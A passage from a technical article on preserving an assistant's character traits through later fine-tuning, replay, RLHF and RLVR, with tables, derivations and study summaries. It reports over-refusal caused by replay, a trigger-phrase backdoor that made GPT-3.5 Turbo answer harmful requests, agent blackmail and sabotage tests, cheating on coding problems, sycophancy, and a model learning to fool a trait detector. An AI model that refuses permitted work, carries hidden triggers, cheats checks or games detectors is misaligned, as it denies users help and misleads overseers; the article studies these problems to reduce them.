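| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
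| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| ER | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| DER | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| DER++ | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Without replay, both models helped with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. For Llama, the drop in refusals was the larger change. DER reversed both changes. It kept harmful compliance near its original level, which was very low for Llama but high for Mistral. Llama also went back to refusing nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts, so DER would not suit a developer who wanted fewer of those refusals.

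ER made both models refuse far more often than they did at the start. Mistral went from complying with half the harmful requests to almost none, and from refusing one in eight harmless requests to two in three. Llama already refused so many of the hard harmless prompts that the table shows little of the change. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless prompts, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.8 to 24.9 per cent under ER but stayed at about the same level, 4.5 per cent, under DER.

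DER++ falls between the other two on most measures, though closer to ER. On XSTest, it raised Llama's needless refusals to 10.5 per cent, less than half the figure for ER, with almost the same protection against harmful requests. On Mistral, a similar reduction in needless refusals on the hard prompts came with a 6-point loss of protection.

The contrast between ER and DER appeared across three random seeds and in a smaller test on Gemma 2 9B. A control run without replay but with the same batches and number of updates changed the rates by at most 3.3 points. However, automated judges did all the scoring, and no human checked the scores.

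### Why imitation overshot

The weight on the replay loss may partly explain why ER overshot so much even though the researchers gave it a fairly balanced set of examples. Replay made up one example in eleven, which in ordinary shuffled training would give a $\lambda$ of 0.1. But this loss averages the replay examples separately from the task examples within each minibatch, so a single replay example can count as much as all the task examples beside it. With minibatches of four, the size used for Gemma, about a third of the minibatches contain at least one replay example, and the effective $\lambda$ is about 0.3. With minibatches of sixteen, it would be nearly 0.8. Anyone copying the ratio of 500 replay examples to 5,000 task examples would need to check how the training program averages them.

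The choice of harmless prompts could also have contributed. The harmful requests in the replay set were plainly worded, while the harmless ones came from a collection designed to look like jailbreaks. A model could fit both by refusing any plainly worded question about something dangerous. It would then tend to refuse the questions in the over-refusal tests, which are plainly worded and only sound dangerous. Harmless examples probably work better when they differ from the harmful ones only in what the user wants.

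Raising the share of harmless examples helped somewhat. With DER++ on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared their usual set, 70 per cent harmful and 30 per cent harmless, with an even split of the same size. In one task order, the even split reduced needless refusals from 58.8 to 48.0 per cent but raised harmful compliance from 8.3 to 13.8 per cent. In another, refusals fell from 64.6 to 50.0 per cent and compliance rose only from 6.7 to 7.9 per cent. These are two runs on one model, which still refused about half the hard harmless prompts with the even split.

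None of this damage shows in the task scores. Mistral's final code completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method, and every replay method slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks compared with training without replay. A developer who looked only at task scores and harmful compliance would choose ER.

Measuring the model's internals would not have exposed the problem either. The researchers extracted the direction in the model's activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, which is similar to a persona vector, and compared it with the same direction in the original model. On Mistral, the cosine similarity was 0.72 after ER and 0.74 after training without replay, although the ER model complied with 1 per cent of harmful requests and the other with 70 per cent. DER kept the similarity at 0.98. A very small shift in a trait vector suggests the model has changed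 little, but a larger shift doesn't show whether the trait grew or shrank.

### The effect of task order

Without replay, the damage depended heavily on task order and was worst when science questions came last. Averaged over all six orders, Mistral complied with 68.7 per cent of harmful requests after the final stage and Llama with 33.5 per cent. Mistral's best and worst orders were 18 points apart, and Llama complied least when code came last, at 20 to 25 per cent. Splitting 5,000 code examples into three successive stages also raised harmful compliance, by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so task variety was not the cause of the erosion.

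With DER++, the order made little difference. Mistral ended between 6.2 and 8.8 per cent in all six orders, and Llama between 0.8 and 2.1. This is a practical argument for replay in a pipeline that changes often, since a developer can rearrange the later stages without finding a safe order each time. Mistral's rate of needless refusals varied more, from 56 to 68 per cent.

### When matching the earlier model is enough

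Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) had earlier judged DER much more favourably in *Unforgotten Safety*. They safety-trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B themselves, on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. Ordinary SFT raised its attack success rate to 66.0 per cent, while DER kept it at 0.5 per cent. On Mistral 7B, the rate was 83.7 per cent with ordinary SFT and 7.1 per cent with DER.

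The two studies are consistent if we account for the model whose outputs each one stored. Alssum and colleagues used a model fresh from safety training, so there was good behaviour to preserve, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a released Mistral assistant that complied with half of all harmful requests. A developer considering DER should test the model straight after character training, including for over-refusal and side effects. If the results show the model is good enough to ship, DER is suitable. If the model has a fault that later training should remove, the replay data need to contain supplied or corrected answers for the prompts where the fault appears.

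DER also needs few examples, probably because each one records a score for every token in the vocabulary, not just the token that came next. Alssum and colleagues tested smaller numbers of examples in a harder setting, where a tenth of the task data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers. The attack success rate was 76.7 per cent without replay, 2.3 per cent with 250 examples, and 3.5 per cent with 50, or 1 per cent of the task data. Replay can thus preserve a trait, at least refusal, when a fair amount of the task data directly contradicts it, and it continued to do so when harmful examples reached 30 per cent of the data.

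In the same setting, the DER model also refused 14.4 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary SFT. The study gives no rate for the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether DER caused those refusals or preserved existing ones. The replayed prompts were all harmful, which may have contributed to the refusals.

### Storing the earlier model's outputs

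DER's stored scores take up far more space than text. For 500 answers of 200 tokens each, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 2 bytes per score, the total is

$$500 \times 200 \times 32{,}000 \times 2 = 6.4 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes}$$

or 6.4 GB. The tokens of the same answers would fit in less than half a megabyte. Newer models often have larger vocabularies. At 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, the scores take 25.6 GB. That is still cheap to keep on disk, but it grows in proportion to the number and length of the answers, and long written reasoning could multiply it by ten or more.

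The developer can avoid storing the earlier model's outputs by running that model on each replay example, which takes an extra forward pass and enough memory for a second copy of the weights. Training with a LoRA adapter removes the need for the copy, because switching off the adapter restores the model as it was at the start of the stage. After several stages, though, that model is no longer the one character training produced.

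Another way is to keep only the highest scores at each position. Storing the top 100, with 4 bytes to identify each token, would take 60 MB in the first example. This discards the scores for most of the tokens to which the earlier model gave low probability. The DER experiments described here all used full outputs.

The simplest way to save resources is to replay text that the earlier model wrote and train on it with ordinary SFT. Shi and colleagues' results for general replay suggest that this works almost as well as matching the earlier model's full probabilities.

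### Refreshing the examples between stages

Answers the model wrote before one stage can be out of date by the next. On-Policy Replay, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed in May 2026, therefore rebuilds the replay set before every new stage. The current model answers prompts from earlier tasks once each, a scorer ranks the answers, and the best go into the next stage as ordinary SFT examples. The method uses no second model or additional loss term.

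The ranking changes what the model learns from its own text. Let $\pi_{old}$ be the model before the new stage, $r$ the score and $\tau$ the lowest score that gets in. The replayed answers then come from

$$q(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{old}(y|x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) \ge \tau]}{Z(x)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training on these answers pulls the model towards its own behaviour with the bad answers removed. Suppose a model shows a trait in 80 per cent of its answers. Replaying a random sample of them trains it towards 80 per cent, and replaying only those that show the trait trains it towards 100, still in its own words. The method thus offers a middle way between DER, which preserves the other 20 per cent, and ER, which may bring in a stranger's style.

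After training on eight tasks in sequence with On-Policy Replay, which mixed in 1 per cent of the model's own earlier answers, Qwen2.5-7B had lost an average of 2.3 points on earlier tasks. It lost 4.3 points when the replayed answers came from the original datasets and 13.9 without replay. Replaying dataset answers at 5 per cent led to more forgetting than replaying the model's own at 1 per cent. The model forgot least, losing 1.0 points, when it was penalised for departing from an earlier copy of itself, but the penalty also blocked some new learning. With the penalty, it scored 27.8 for summarising meetings, compared with 63.8 with On-Policy Replay.

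These figures need independent confirmation. When the method ranks answers by the model's own confidence, Qwen3-8B's reported scores are exactly 2.58 points above Qwen2.5-7B's on all eight tasks. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to differ by the same amount on every task, so the Qwen3 results can't count as a replication, and they cast some doubt on the rest of the table. The general idea has better support, since other groups have also found that a model forgets less when it trains on its own recent answers.

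Anyone adapting the method to a trait should change how it selects answers. Ranking answers across prompts removes the prompts the model answers badly, and those prompts mattered most in the *GR-SAP* experiments. It would be safer to sample several answers to each prompt, keep the best one, and rewrite it if it lacks the trait.

Repeated refreshing can also slowly weaken a trait, because each new set comes from a model that may already have lost a little of it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), models went through repeated cycles of SFT on synthetic data, and their persona traits mostly persisted or faded, and seldom grew stronger. The tests used only 12 questions per trait, so they could easily have missed a small change in one cycle. If each of five stages lost 5 per cent of a trait, about 77 per cent would remain at the end. Keeping a fixed set of answers from the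 original character model, and scoring each refreshed set against it, would reveal such a decline early.

### From refusal to other traits

General safety data cannot replace examples of the trait itself. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen assistants on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was right, such as preserving research data so that others could reproduce a result. They then asked the models about situations where keeping or sharing data was wrong, such as handling the personal data of an app's users. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4 per cent before fine-tuning to between 12 and 31 per cent afterwards, while scores on broad alignment tests hardly changed.

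Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the problem, even when they outnumbered the task data four to one. Adding 50 examples of good privacy advice returned the models to about their original rates. Those 50 came from the same generated set as the test questions, so this result reflects nearly ideal conditions for replay. A developer who had to guess which situations were at risk would need more examples.

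In Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment, by contrast, general safety replay protected values as well as refusal. Chemistry lessons mostly don't involve values, which may be why general replay was enough. The research examples, however, taught a habit that was wrong in a related situation, and only examples from that situation corrected it. Before each later stage, it is therefore worth checking which behaviours in the new data would be wrong in other situations, and adding trait examples from those situations.

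Replay can also leave a model that behaves well only on prompts like the replayed ones. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 ordinary refusals and 100 harmful examples whose requests all ended with the same three nonsense words. The trained model gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of plain requests and to 63.3 per cent of requests ending in those words. This was a deliberate attack, but a model could also learn by accident to show a trait only on certain kinds of prompt if all the trait examples were short chats and all the new data were agent tasks. Trait tests after replay should include formats that were absent from the replay examples.

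A trait of manner, such as warmth, is harder to preserve than refusal because the manner of every task answer competes with the replayed examples. If 500 warm replies are mixed with 5,000 plain task answers, only about 9 per cent of the examples are warm. The model can fit both sets by being warm in conversations like the replayed ones and plain when doing tasks. If the assistant should also show the trait during tasks, rewriting some of the task answers in character will probably work better than adding separate conversations.

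The overshoot will look different for each trait. Too much replay of candour might produce gratuitous criticism, and too much replay of encouraging independent thinking might lead the model to withhold answers from people who just need them. The replay set therefore needs a counterpart to the harmless requests used for refusal, made up of cases that resemble the ones calling for the trait but in which a good assistant would not show it. The experience with refusal suggests making these a third to a half of the set and testing for overshoot from the first run.

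No one seems to have published a direct test that replays examples of a trait such as candour or curiosity during ordinary later SFT and measures how much of the trait survives. The evidence that a few hundred examples are enough comes from refusal, which takes one recognisable form and which most later data don't involve, so for other traits that number is only a starting point for a trial.

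## Keeping a trait through preference optimization and reinforcement learning

In SFT, a developer can read every answer the model will learn from, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers and the reward determines which become more likely. If answers that show a trait consistently score lower than answers that don't, training removes the trait, even if nobody meant the reward to measure it.

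InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained with RLHF, sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) suspected that their instructions to raters were the cause. They had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows, so raters may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model learned the same preference. If the model had already been through character training for candour, this stage would have worked against that training.

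### How much a reward changes a trait

RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference copy. For one prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference copy gives answer $y$, $R(y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

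subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, $R(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ has the same value for every answer. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows in full, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose that every answer with the trait earns a reward of $r_1$ and every answer without it earns $r_0$. If the model showed the trait with probability $q_0$ before the stage and shows it with probability $q$ at the optimum, then

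$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\, e^{(r_1 - r_0)/\beta}$$

A model that shows a trait 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of showing it. If the trait lowers the reward by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, those odds are multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. The new odds are about 1.22 to 1, so the model shows the trait about 55 per cent of the time. The table gives the result for other values of $\beta$.

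| $\beta$ | Trait after training, per cent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 |

A reward gap of 1 is not extreme. It means that raters choose the answer without the trait 73 per cent of the time, because Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model so that the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a 55 per cent preference is enough to cut the trait from 90 to 55 per cent, because the log odds are then 0.2, and dividing by 0.1 again gives 2. InstructGPT's trained raters agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so a developer could easily mistake a 55 per cent preference for noise. DPO has the same optimum, which is why a five-to-one majority in DPO pairs multiplied the odds by $5^{10}$ in the earlier example.

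A developer can estimate the gap before training by taking a few hundred answers that show the trait, having a model rewrite each without it while keeping the content, and scoring both versions with the reward model. The average difference divided by $\beta$ gives a rough forecast of the change in log odds. If the training program rescales rewards within each batch, the gap needs the same rescaling. Real runs usually stop short of the optimum, and rewards vary among answers that share a trait, so the forecast indicates the direction and rough size of the pressure on the trait better than it predicts a final score.

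The KL divergence that training programs report is a poor warning sign that a trait is being lost. Completely losing a trait that appeared in 90 per cent of answers adds only $\log 10$, or 2.3, to the divergence for a whole answer. A change of 0.01 per token that has nothing to do with the trait adds 5 over an answer of 500 tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts forgetting, but they measured forgetting on capability benchmarks. A small divergence is therefore reassuring about capabilities but much weaker evidence that a single trait has survived.

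### Training without a penalty

Some recipes leave out the KL penalty. The best strategy is then to put all the probability on the answers with the highest reward (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022). The formula no longer limits how much of the trait disappears, however small the reward gap.

A trait can vanish even when responses with and without it earn the same reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that a simplified model choosing among a fixed set of answers ends up always giving the same one when trained with REINFORCE or GRPO, without a penalty and with a small enough learning rate. If several answers are equally correct, chance decides which one survives. So if a candid solution and an evasive one both pass a checker, training could still leave only the evasive kind.

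A weak penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the ideal solution raises the probability of all correct answers and keeps their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a language model may be unable to represent that solution but can easily learn to repeat a few correct answers. With a small $\beta$, training therefore tends towards repetition. The prediction is qualitative, but it gives developers reason to check whether answers are becoming more alike, as well as whether the trait's average score is falling.

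### Replay inside RLHF

InstructGPT was also an early case of replay in this setting. RLHF had made the model worse at several public language tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed GPT-3's pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, a method they called PPO-ptx. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

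In the first expectation, $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is an answer newly written by the model being trained, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which compares the model with its copy from the end of SFT. In the second expectation, $x$ is a passage of pretraining text, and the term rises when the model predicts the passage well. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of this replay. When $\gamma$ is zero, the objective is ordinary RLHF.

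PPO-ptx reduced the drops in performance on all the affected tests, and the model scored higher than the original GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. Raters liked the answers about as much as before.

Raising the KL penalty worked less well than replay. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored scores on the two reading tests that Ouyang and colleagues used for this comparison. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results. Replay probably worked better because the replayed text directly exercises the skills that were fading, while the penalty applies only to customers' prompts.

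PPO-ptx protected the model's capabilities, not its character. Pretraining text comes from many different writers, and replaying it keeps the model good at predicting all of them. To protect a trait, a developer would replace the pretraining passages with conversations that show the trait and compute the second term only on the assistant's answers. The results with pretraining text don't show how well that would work.

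In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) grouped earlier examples by similarity and replayed high-scoring ones from each group during PPO. This covers more skills than a random sample of the same size. If raters dislike a trait, however, selecting by a score that reflects their preferences would discard the examples the developer needs, so a separate trait judge should make the selection.

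### Training on examples and preferences together

Replay adds an old objective to a new stage. A more thorough approach abolishes the sequence and trains on both objectives from the start. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, make the case for this with SFT and DPO. They judge a model by the combined loss

$$w L_{DPO} + (1-w) L_{SFT}$$

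where $w$ is the importance of the preferences, between 0 and 1. When DPO comes first and SFT second, the second stage moves the model towards the minimum of the SFT loss, wherever that leaves the DPO loss. Fernando and colleagues proved that for some datasets the combined loss then stays a fixed distance above its minimum, however long both stages run and whatever the value of $w$. The proof covers a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. It doesn't mean that every sequence does badly. If one setting of the weights minimises both losses, a sequence may find it.

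At each training step, their simpler remedy, ALRIGHT, uses a batch of preference pairs with probability $w$ and a batch of SFT examples otherwise. On average, this follows the gradient of the combined loss. In the same simplified model, the distance from the minimum shrinks roughly as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

A second method, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever objective is doing worse. It measures how far each loss is above the lowest value that training on that loss alone can reach, multiplies the two distances by $w$ and $1-w$, and picks the objective with the larger result. Estimating the lowest values takes two extra training runs, but a developer can reuse the estimates when trying other values of $w$. To save memory, the method can compare the losses at intervals instead of at every step. Comparing them too rarely made the model swing back and forth between the objectives.

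Fernando and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3 8B, using human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness for DPO and instructions answered by GPT-4 for SFT. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with answers from the preference dataset. The table gives each model's win rate.

| Method | $w$ = 0.25 | $w$ = 0.5 | $w$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
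| Both losses at every step | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

All three joint methods had win rates at least 18 percentage points higher than sequential training. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by at most 3 points and followed no clear pattern. Computing both losses at every step took up to 58 per cent longer than sequential training, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took only slightly longer.

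These results suggest a way to keep a trait during later SFT. If character training used preference pairs, as in the first stage of Maiya and colleagues' recipe, the developer can insert batches of those pairs among the batches of code. Each pair contrasts a preferred manner with a rejected one, which a replayed SFT example doesn't. But the experiments measured overall preference, not any particular trait, and a combined loss can only produce a compromise when the two datasets train opposite behaviour.

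### Rewards that check only the answer

In RLVR, the program that checks the answer ignores manner, but it can still select for one. If a model solves more problems when it writes tersely, rewarding correct solutions also rewards terseness. *PerMix-RLVR* describes this as a filter on styles. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimum multiplies the probability of each style by

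$$1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the share of problems the original model solves in that style.

Suppose a tutor explains its steps warmly in 90 per cent of answers and is terse in the rest. It solves 60 per cent of problems when warm and 80 per cent when terse. Training with a $\beta$ of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a warm answer by 0.79, so the share of warm answers falls only to 88 per cent. Even a very small $\beta$ can't push the share below 87 per cent at the ideal optimum, because the multiplier never falls below 60/80. Further stages on the same problems can't push it below 87 per cent either, because the model soon solves nearly all of them in both styles. But if each of five stages brought harder problems, with the same initial success rates for each style, the share could fall to about 74 per cent.

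Much more of a trait is lost when it makes the checker fail every answer. If the tutor leaves the last step to the student, $\mu$ is zero for those answers. A habit that appears in 90 per cent of answers then falls to about 60 per cent at a $\beta$ of 0.5 and almost disappears at 0.1. This is the conflict between tutoring and answer-checking described earlier, and it needs a different checker.

*PerMix-RLVR* (April 2026) tested how RLVR affects a model's response to personas in the prompt, such as a mathematician, a carpenter or a kindergartener. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and tested it with 16 personas on MATH500, a set of harder problems. Their stability score divides accuracy under the worst persona by accuracy under the best, so a score of 1 means accuracy was the same under every persona. A separate test, PersonaGym, scored how consistently the model stayed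 in character.

The PerMix-RLVR method changes only the prompts. It pairs each training problem with a persona drawn at random from a pool that excludes the test personas. The reward still depends only on the answer.

| Training | MATH500 accuracy, average | Accuracy, worst persona | Stability | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.5 | 28.6 | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT on ordinary solutions | 34.6 | 30.3 | 0.805 | 2.53 |
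| SFT on solutions rewritten in persona | 37.4 | 24.8 | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| RLVR | 46.8 | 34.0 | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 47.1 | 41.0 | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Ordinary RLVR made accuracy depend less on the persona, but it also made the model slightly worse at staying in character. Compared with ordinary RLVR, mixing in personas raised stability by 21.2 per cent and role-play consistency by 11.4 per cent, with no loss of average accuracy. Most of the gain in stability came from the worst persona, under which the model solved 7 percentage points more problems. This is probably because the model had practised reasoning correctly in many styles, rather than only in its usual ones as in ordinary RLVR.

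SFT on ordinary solutions scored nearly as well on stability as PerMix-RLVR, but it had the worst role-play score in the table. The model had apparently become steadier by responding less to the persona, so a high stability score isn't always a good sign. SFT also reduced consistency much more than RLVR did, by 0.66 points against 0.13, which fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

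All of this concerns personas that a prompt requests, and a model could become better at playing a carpenter while losing its own candour. To adapt the method, a developer might describe the assistant's character in the system prompt for some of the RLVR problems, so that the model practises solving them in character. It is not known whether the model would keep that manner without the prompt, so the developer would have to test for this.

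### Rewarding the trait during reinforcement learning

A developer can add tasks that reward the trait, rather than replay old answers. The model then practises the trait in answers it generates during the stage, so the examples can't go out of date.

Anthropic did this for harmlessness. Most of its existing tasks were a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' messages but added definitions of software tools and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, so the tasks remained conversations. The researchers then trained a model built on Claude Sonnet 4's base model with different mixtures of old and new tasks.

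The mixtures with the new tasks improved faster on tests in which an agent could gain by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. The post describes the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial in its introduction but as small but significant in its detailed results, and the second description is the safer one. The gain is still useful because the change needed no new user requests. A developer whose assistant loses its character in agent tasks could try adding tool definitions to existing trait conversations before writing new agent tasks.

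Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested a much broader set of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated conversations for these traits across twelve fields such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine without a doctor's help asks only for calming films. A model trained in the usual way suggested some films, while the trait-trained model first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

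These conversations made up 5 per cent of the reinforcement learning data. The comparison model received standard data instead and was trained with the same amount of compute. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the starting model had received no synthetic documents to prepare it for this training, so the method doesn't depend on early character training.

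In a control experiment, the reward mattered more than the conversations. Scores improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when the team rewarded the trait, but on none when it used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. Adding prompts about candour to a reinforcement learning stage is therefore unlikely to preserve candour if the existing reward model scores the answers.

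The effects also spread to other fields. A model trained with trait rewards only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible coding problems, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This transfer matters to a developer who can't write a trait task for every situation.

The clearest drawback was that the trait-trained model refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations and from 13 to 24 per cent on the alignment tests. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, since the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that both models answered. Capability scores also rose, by 5 points on GPQA and 7 points on a software engineering test. There is no obvious reason why trait data should improve programming that much, so some of the difference may come from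 chance variation between training runs.

A prompt meant to elicit bad behaviour also had less effect on the trait-trained model than on the comparison model. The prompt asked for poor medical guidance, and it lowered the trait-trained model's average score on five health tests from 0.46 to 0.34, and the comparison model's from 0.40 to 0.14. Both models responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful guidance, so the trait-trained model had not stopped following prompts in general.

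In the fine-tuning on bad medical advice described earlier, the trait-trained model's advantage varied a lot from test to test. On general questions about alignment, it lost 0.07 points and the comparison model lost 0.46, but on OpenAI's test of compliance with its written specification, the losses were 0.16 and 0.27. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, although a model with the same amount of standard reinforcement learning was available. Repeating the fine-tuning on that model would show how much of the resistance came from the traits.

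These experiments show that a small share of trait tasks can strengthen traits even when most of the stage is spent training other things. They don't measure whether the tasks would preserve a character trained earlier, but preserving a trait should generally require less pressure than strengthening it. The safest plan is to include trait tasks from the start of the stage, while the model still shows the trait often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

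### When the reward opposes the trait

None of this removes a reward for the opposite behaviour. Replay in particular only bargains with it, as a simplified calculation shows. Let the trait lower the reward by $d$, let $q$ be the probability that the model shows it, and add replayed trait examples with weight $\gamma$, as in PPO-ptx. Training then maximises

$$-dq - \beta D_{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0) + \gamma \log q$$

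Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} - \frac{d}{\beta} + \frac{\gamma}{\beta q}$$

The trait stays at its original level $q_0$ only if the replay weight $\gamma$ equals $d q_0$, where $d$ is the reward gap. In the first example, where $d$ is 1, the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5 and the trait starts at 90 per cent, the replay weight has to be 0.9. A weight of 0.3 leaves the trait at 73 per cent. If a new reward model doubles the gap, a weight of 0.9 is no longer enough, and the trait falls to 69 per cent. Without a KL penalty, the trait settles at $\gamma/d$, so with the original gap a weight of 0.3 would leave it at 30 per cent.

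The calculation also assumes that the replayed prompts resemble the rewarded ones. If they differ, the model may keep the trait only on prompts like the replayed ones, which can also happen after SFT.

Correcting the reward is more direct. Adding a bonus $c$ to every answer that shows the trait changes the exponent in the odds formula from $-d/\beta$ to $(c-d)/\beta$, so a bonus equal to the gap $d$ cancels the pressure against the trait for any $\beta$. A larger bonus makes the trait more common than it was before. In the example, a bonus of 1.5 raises it from 90 to 96 per cent, so it may appear in answers where it doesn't belong.

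*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a reward correction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with the user's mistake, just large enough that training doesn't increase sycophancy. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one the uncorrected reward would have produced, so the rest of the reward keeps as much of its effect as possible. A developer could reverse the condition and require that training not make a good trait rarer.

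The correction depends on a detector that recognises the behaviour during training, and the model may learn to fool it. For example, a candour detector might respond to phrases such as "to be honest", which the model can add to an evasive answer. A second judge, or people, should therefore score some of the answers throughout the run. A general-purpose reward model is not a safe substitute. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training answers for difficult agent scenarios, filtering with the preference model from their RLHF worked even worse than filtering with a prompted judge, probably because the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in those scenarios.

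If the problem comes from preference pairs, the developer can filter them before training a reward model or running DPO, but removing every pair in which the rejected answer shows the trait and the chosen one doesn't would overcorrect. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ in the trait and raters preferred the answer without it in 730. Deleting all 730 leaves 270 pairs that all favour the trait, and training on them would push the trait's frequency towards 100 per cent. Deleting 460 of the 730 leaves an even split and a reward gap of about zero between answers with and without the trait. Deleting pairs also discards information about accuracy and clarity, so it is better to rewrite the preferred answer to include the trait and ask raters to compare the pair again, where the budget allows.

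Trait tasks suit cases where the developer can't change the main reward, for instance because it comes from users' ratings. They work only as far as the behaviour spreads to other prompts. The health experiment suggests it can spread a long way, but when Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers in one format, the model's behaviour changed only in that format. Adding a trait criterion to the tasks that cause the problem avoids relying on this spread. Reflection did this when it added graders for needless questions to Beam's reward.

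The last option is to let the reward stage weaken the trait and train it again afterwards. This makes sense when the stage teaches something valuable that the developer can't separate from the preference against the trait, and when the pipeline allows a character stage at the end. Retraining will undo part of what raters asked for, and the developer will have to repeat it after every future update with the same reward. If the reward stage has made the trait very rare, retraining should begin with SFT.

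Before choosing, the developer should read a sample of the pairs in which the answer showing the trait lost, or of the answers that showed it and scored low. Raters may have marked down a candid answer because it was rude, or an answer that encouraged the user to think for themselves because the user was in a hurry. In those cases the reward scores the answers correctly, and the character training needs better examples of when and how to show the trait.

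## Choosing a combination: a worked example with costs

This case and its numbers are invented, except for numbers attributed to a published source. A company sells a coding assistant built on an open model with 27 billion parameters. It trains the model with SFT on 5,000 coding examples, then RLHF on 10,000 prompts with raters who favour direct answers, then RLVR on 10,000 tasks. It now wants the assistant to help users reason for themselves, and the habit has to last through all three stages.

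### Defining the trait and setting limits

The company first decides when the assistant should hold back an answer. A learner should get a hint or a question that leaves the next step to them, and anyone who simply needs an answer should get one. A learner who asks again after a hint should also get the answer. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) support this last rule in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*. They analysed 9,490 tutoring chats and found that students using real products often bypassed hints to pursue their own goals, which they argue is not necessarily bad for learning.

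After each stage, the company runs four tests. The control is a checkpoint without character training, saved at the same point in the company's existing pipeline.

| Test | Prompts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learners' questions where the assistant leaves the next step to the user | 1,000 | At least 68 per cent |
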